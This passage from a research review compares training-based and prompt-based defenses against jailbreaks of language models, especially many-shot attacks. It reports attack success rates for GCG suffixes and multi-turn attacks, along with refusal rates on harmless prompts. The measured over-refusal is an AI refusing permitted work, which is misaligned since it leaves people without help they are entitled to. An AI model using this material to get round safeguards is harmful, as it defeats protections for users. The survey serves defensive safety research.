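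Much longer prompts could also weaken the defense for reasons unrelated to learning, since Kim and colleagues found that prompt length mattered more than harmful content. Fine-tuning on short prompts with harmful demonstrations might not prevent this.

### An attempt that damaged both kinds of learning

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to stop the attack without training, by adding vectors to the model's activations. They wanted to make the difference between the user's text and the model's own more noticeable, so that the model would stop treating the fake answers as its own. They tried different vectors, layers and strengths, but every version either was too weak to stop the jailbreaks or disrupted normal in-context processing along with them.

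This result isn't strong evidence for a single learning mechanism with no safeguard. Such a mechanism would produce it, but a crude change to the activations could also do so by damaging two separate mechanisms at once. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model treated the unfamiliar vectors as noise. Fine-tuning the same model gave a different result, which shows how much the choice of intervention matters. Anyone who had tried only the vectors might have concluded that harmful and harmless learning were inseparable.

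### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is partway between output training and RR, because it perturbs a model's activations during training but the training loss still depends on what the model writes. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses a targeted version, in which the perturbation pushes the model toward a specific harmful answer.

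Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns those activations into an answer. At each step, an algorithm looks for a small vector δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

Here L is a loss that falls as the given answer becomes likelier. Training then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make a refusal likely despite the disturbance:

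min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

A limit on the length of δ keeps the disturbance from overwriting the prompt. The team disturbed activations at four layers, only on the prompt tokens, and used ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities.

If harmful demonstrations work by moving a request's activations toward compliance, LAT trains the model against a worst-case version of that movement. This training doesn't have to prevent the movement, because the later layers could refuse even if the demonstrations shift the activations as before.

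Sheshadri and colleagues included a many-shot attack, but they combined it with GCG, which adds an optimized string to the prompt. The combination succeeded 16.5% of the time on ordinary Llama-3-8B, 3.3% after refusal training alone, and 0% after refusal training combined with LAT and a similar method applied to the model's input vectors. GCG without demonstrations succeeded 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9% of the time against the same three models. Since the demonstrations added nothing to the attack on the ordinary model, the 0% result is weak evidence that LAT stops a model from learning from them.

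The full recipe lowered Llama-3's MMLU score from 63.8 to 61.3, while refusal training left it at 63.9. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The team didn't report results on a task that depends on learning from examples in the prompt.

### Representation bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, changed RR's loss. Their method, RepBend, compares the activations of the original model and the one in training, as RR does, but its loss has four terms:

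L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β cos(A_u) + γ KL

Training keeps the change in activations on safe text, v_s, small and makes the change on unsafe text, v_u, large. The third term, cos(A_u), is the average cosine similarity among the new activations for unsafe requests. Raising it pulls those activations toward a common direction to produce consistent refusals instead of gibberish. The last term, the KL divergence, penalizes changes in the model's predictions on safe text. The constants α, β and γ set the balance among the terms.

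RR stops pushing a harmful activation once it is at a right angle to the original, while RepBend rewards distance from the original without limit. If training moved an activation from (3, 4) to (30, 40), its direction would stay the same, so RR's loss would remain at its maximum of 1, but RepBend would reward the move of 45 units.

The team compared RepBend with the public rerouted models and with versions of RR that they trained on their own data. The table's values are percentages, except in the last column, which averages eight benchmarks.

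| Model | Average attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 34.0 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| Public RR | 8.0 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| Retrained RR | 8.6 | 89.2 | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 3.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.6 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| Public RR | 11.7 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
| Retrained RR | 19.2 | 97.6 | 59.0 |
| RepBend | 3.2 | 93.6 | 57.7 |

RepBend had the lowest attack success rates but slightly reduced capability. On Llama-3, retraining RR on different data raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 52.4% to 89.2% with almost no loss of protection. RR's over-refusal therefore depends heavily on its training text. However, the new data included prompts from WildJailbreak, the source of this test, which probably helped.

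All eight attacks used single-turn prompts without demonstrations. Yousefpour and colleagues found that fine-tuning a RepBend model on unsafe data taught it the harmful content again. If demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning, as Chen and colleagues propose, enough of them might do the same, so a many-shot test would be worth running.

The team also measured the distance between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. It was much larger after RepBend, especially in later layers. This kind of defense can therefore widen the separation between harmful and harmless text, so finding a clean division in a defended model doesn't show that the original model had one.

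### X-Boundary

X-Boundary, a method from Lu and colleagues, keeps RR's two losses and adds a third to reduce over-refusal. They think over-refusal occurs because rerouting also disrupts harmless text, such as an answer about the health effects of methamphetamine, when its activations are close to those of harmful text. The third loss pushes the model's activations for refusals toward a right angle with the original activations for these borderline answers. They use refusals because they expect most rerouted harmful activations to end up near refusal activations.

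They also added multi-turn attacks to the harmful set and answers to 500 borderline prompts to the retain set. In the next table, RR also used the multi-turn data, and supervised fine-tuning trained the model to refuse in multi-turn conversations. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | RR | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 58.5 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
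| RedQueen success | 25.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Crescendo success | 34.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| XSTest refusals | 6.8 | 27.2 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| OR-Bench refusals | 8.0 | 22.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| PHTest refusals | 13.7 | 57.3 | 52.0 | 28.7 |
| MMLU score | 68.3 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K score | 79.1 | 76.2 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| HumanEval score (coding) | 59.2 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |

RedQueen prompts disguise a harmful aim as an effort to prevent harm, and PHTest is another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. X-Boundary matched RR's protection with far fewer refusals. The OR-Bench result makes X-Boundary look somewhat better than it is, because the 500 borderline prompts came from a larger version of that benchmark.

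On Llama-3, supervised fine-tuning protected the model about as well as RR did, but it did more damage to the model's mathematics and coding abilities. On Mistral, it was clearly worse than RR, as ActorAttack succeeded 37.5% of the time against it and 15.0% of the time against RR. So training on outputs can also provide much of RR's protection against conversational attacks, but not equally well on every model.

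Most of the improvement against multi-turn attacks came from the training data. On Qwen2.5-7B, RR with only single-turn data lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 76.0% to 63.0%. Using multi-turn data lowered it to 15.5% but raised OR-Bench refusals from 6.7% to 34.0%. Including borderline prompts in the retain set brought refusals back down to 6.3%, and the extra loss mainly helped on XSTest and other benchmarks less like the training data. The type of harmful text in training largely determined which attacks failed, as one would expect if the defense works by checking content.

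RR did badly on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. On a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, it lowered the success rate of plain HarmBench requests only from 55.4% to 52.8%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 16.3% and X-Boundary to 13.3%. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models' activations differ from those of standard models. Results on the original rerouted models may not carry over to newer kinds of model.

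### Can training on short attacks stop long ones?

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied whether a defense can work on attacks longer than those used in training, in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*. They concluded that to resist an adversarial suffix of length M, a model only needs training on suffixes of length proportional to √M.

Their proof concerns a much simpler system than a language model: a single attention layer that learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. An attacker adds M further examples and shifts their inputs by a limited amount, but their labels stay as they were. After training against such attacks, the system's error has an upper bound that depends on:

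√M_test / M_train

With 20 altered examples in training, this ratio is 0.5 for an attack with 100 and 1 for an attack with 400. Defending against an attack four times as long therefore requires training examples only twice as long.

The team then trained five open language models against GCG suffixes. In every experiment, training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks with suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%. Success rates rose with the ratio, as the theory predicts.

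This is encouraging for many-shot defenses, but the comparison is only approximate. A suffix is an optimized string, not a series of demonstrations, and the altered examples in the proof keep their original labels, whereas harmful demonstrations teach a different response. The result is also compatible with Anil and colleagues' finding. Training on ten shots and testing on 30 gives a ratio of about 0.55, the same as training on 20 tokens and testing on 120. In both cases, training helped, but longer attacks remained more effective than shorter ones.

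### Comparing the defenses

Two defenses from 2026 don't change the model's weights. Chen and colleagues' SafeEnd adds one refusal after the request. The other, in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, adds benign demonstrations when a detector finds harmful ones. It keeps the user's examples because deleting them could damage in-context learning. This defense may work less well when the harmful examples are varied. It also depends on benign examples counteracting harmful ones, which may not happen in every model. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* tested four models and found that benign demonstrations reduced harmful compliance in some and increased it in others.

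The table includes SafeEnd because, unlike most of the activation-based defenses, it has many-shot results. "Benign ICL" means a test that requires a model to learn from harmless examples.

| Defense | What training changes | Many-shot test | Benign ICL test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Activations on harmful text | None published | None, only few-shot benchmarks | Strong on single prompts, weak over conversations |
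| Fine-tuning by Anil and colleagues | Final answer after up to 10 shots | Up to 30 shots | Yes, but the model may have had nothing left to learn | Intercept rose, slope stayed |
| Fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery | Final answer after 8 to 65 shots | Up to 48 shots | Parity task, preserved | Harmful slope flat on three of four sets |
| LAT | Answers under disturbed activations | Only combined with GCG | None | Success fell from 16.5% to 0% |
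| RepBend | Activations, pushed further than in RR | None | None, only general benchmarks | Lower attack success than RR on single prompts |
| X-Boundary | RR plus separation from borderline text | None, only multi-turn attacks | None, only general benchmarks | RR's protection with fewer refusals |
| Short-to-long training | Answers after short suffixes | None, only suffixes up to 120 tokens | None | At least 30% fewer successes |
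| SafeEnd | Nothing | Yes | None, only general benchmarks | Success on Llama-3.1 fell from 63.5% to 4.2% |
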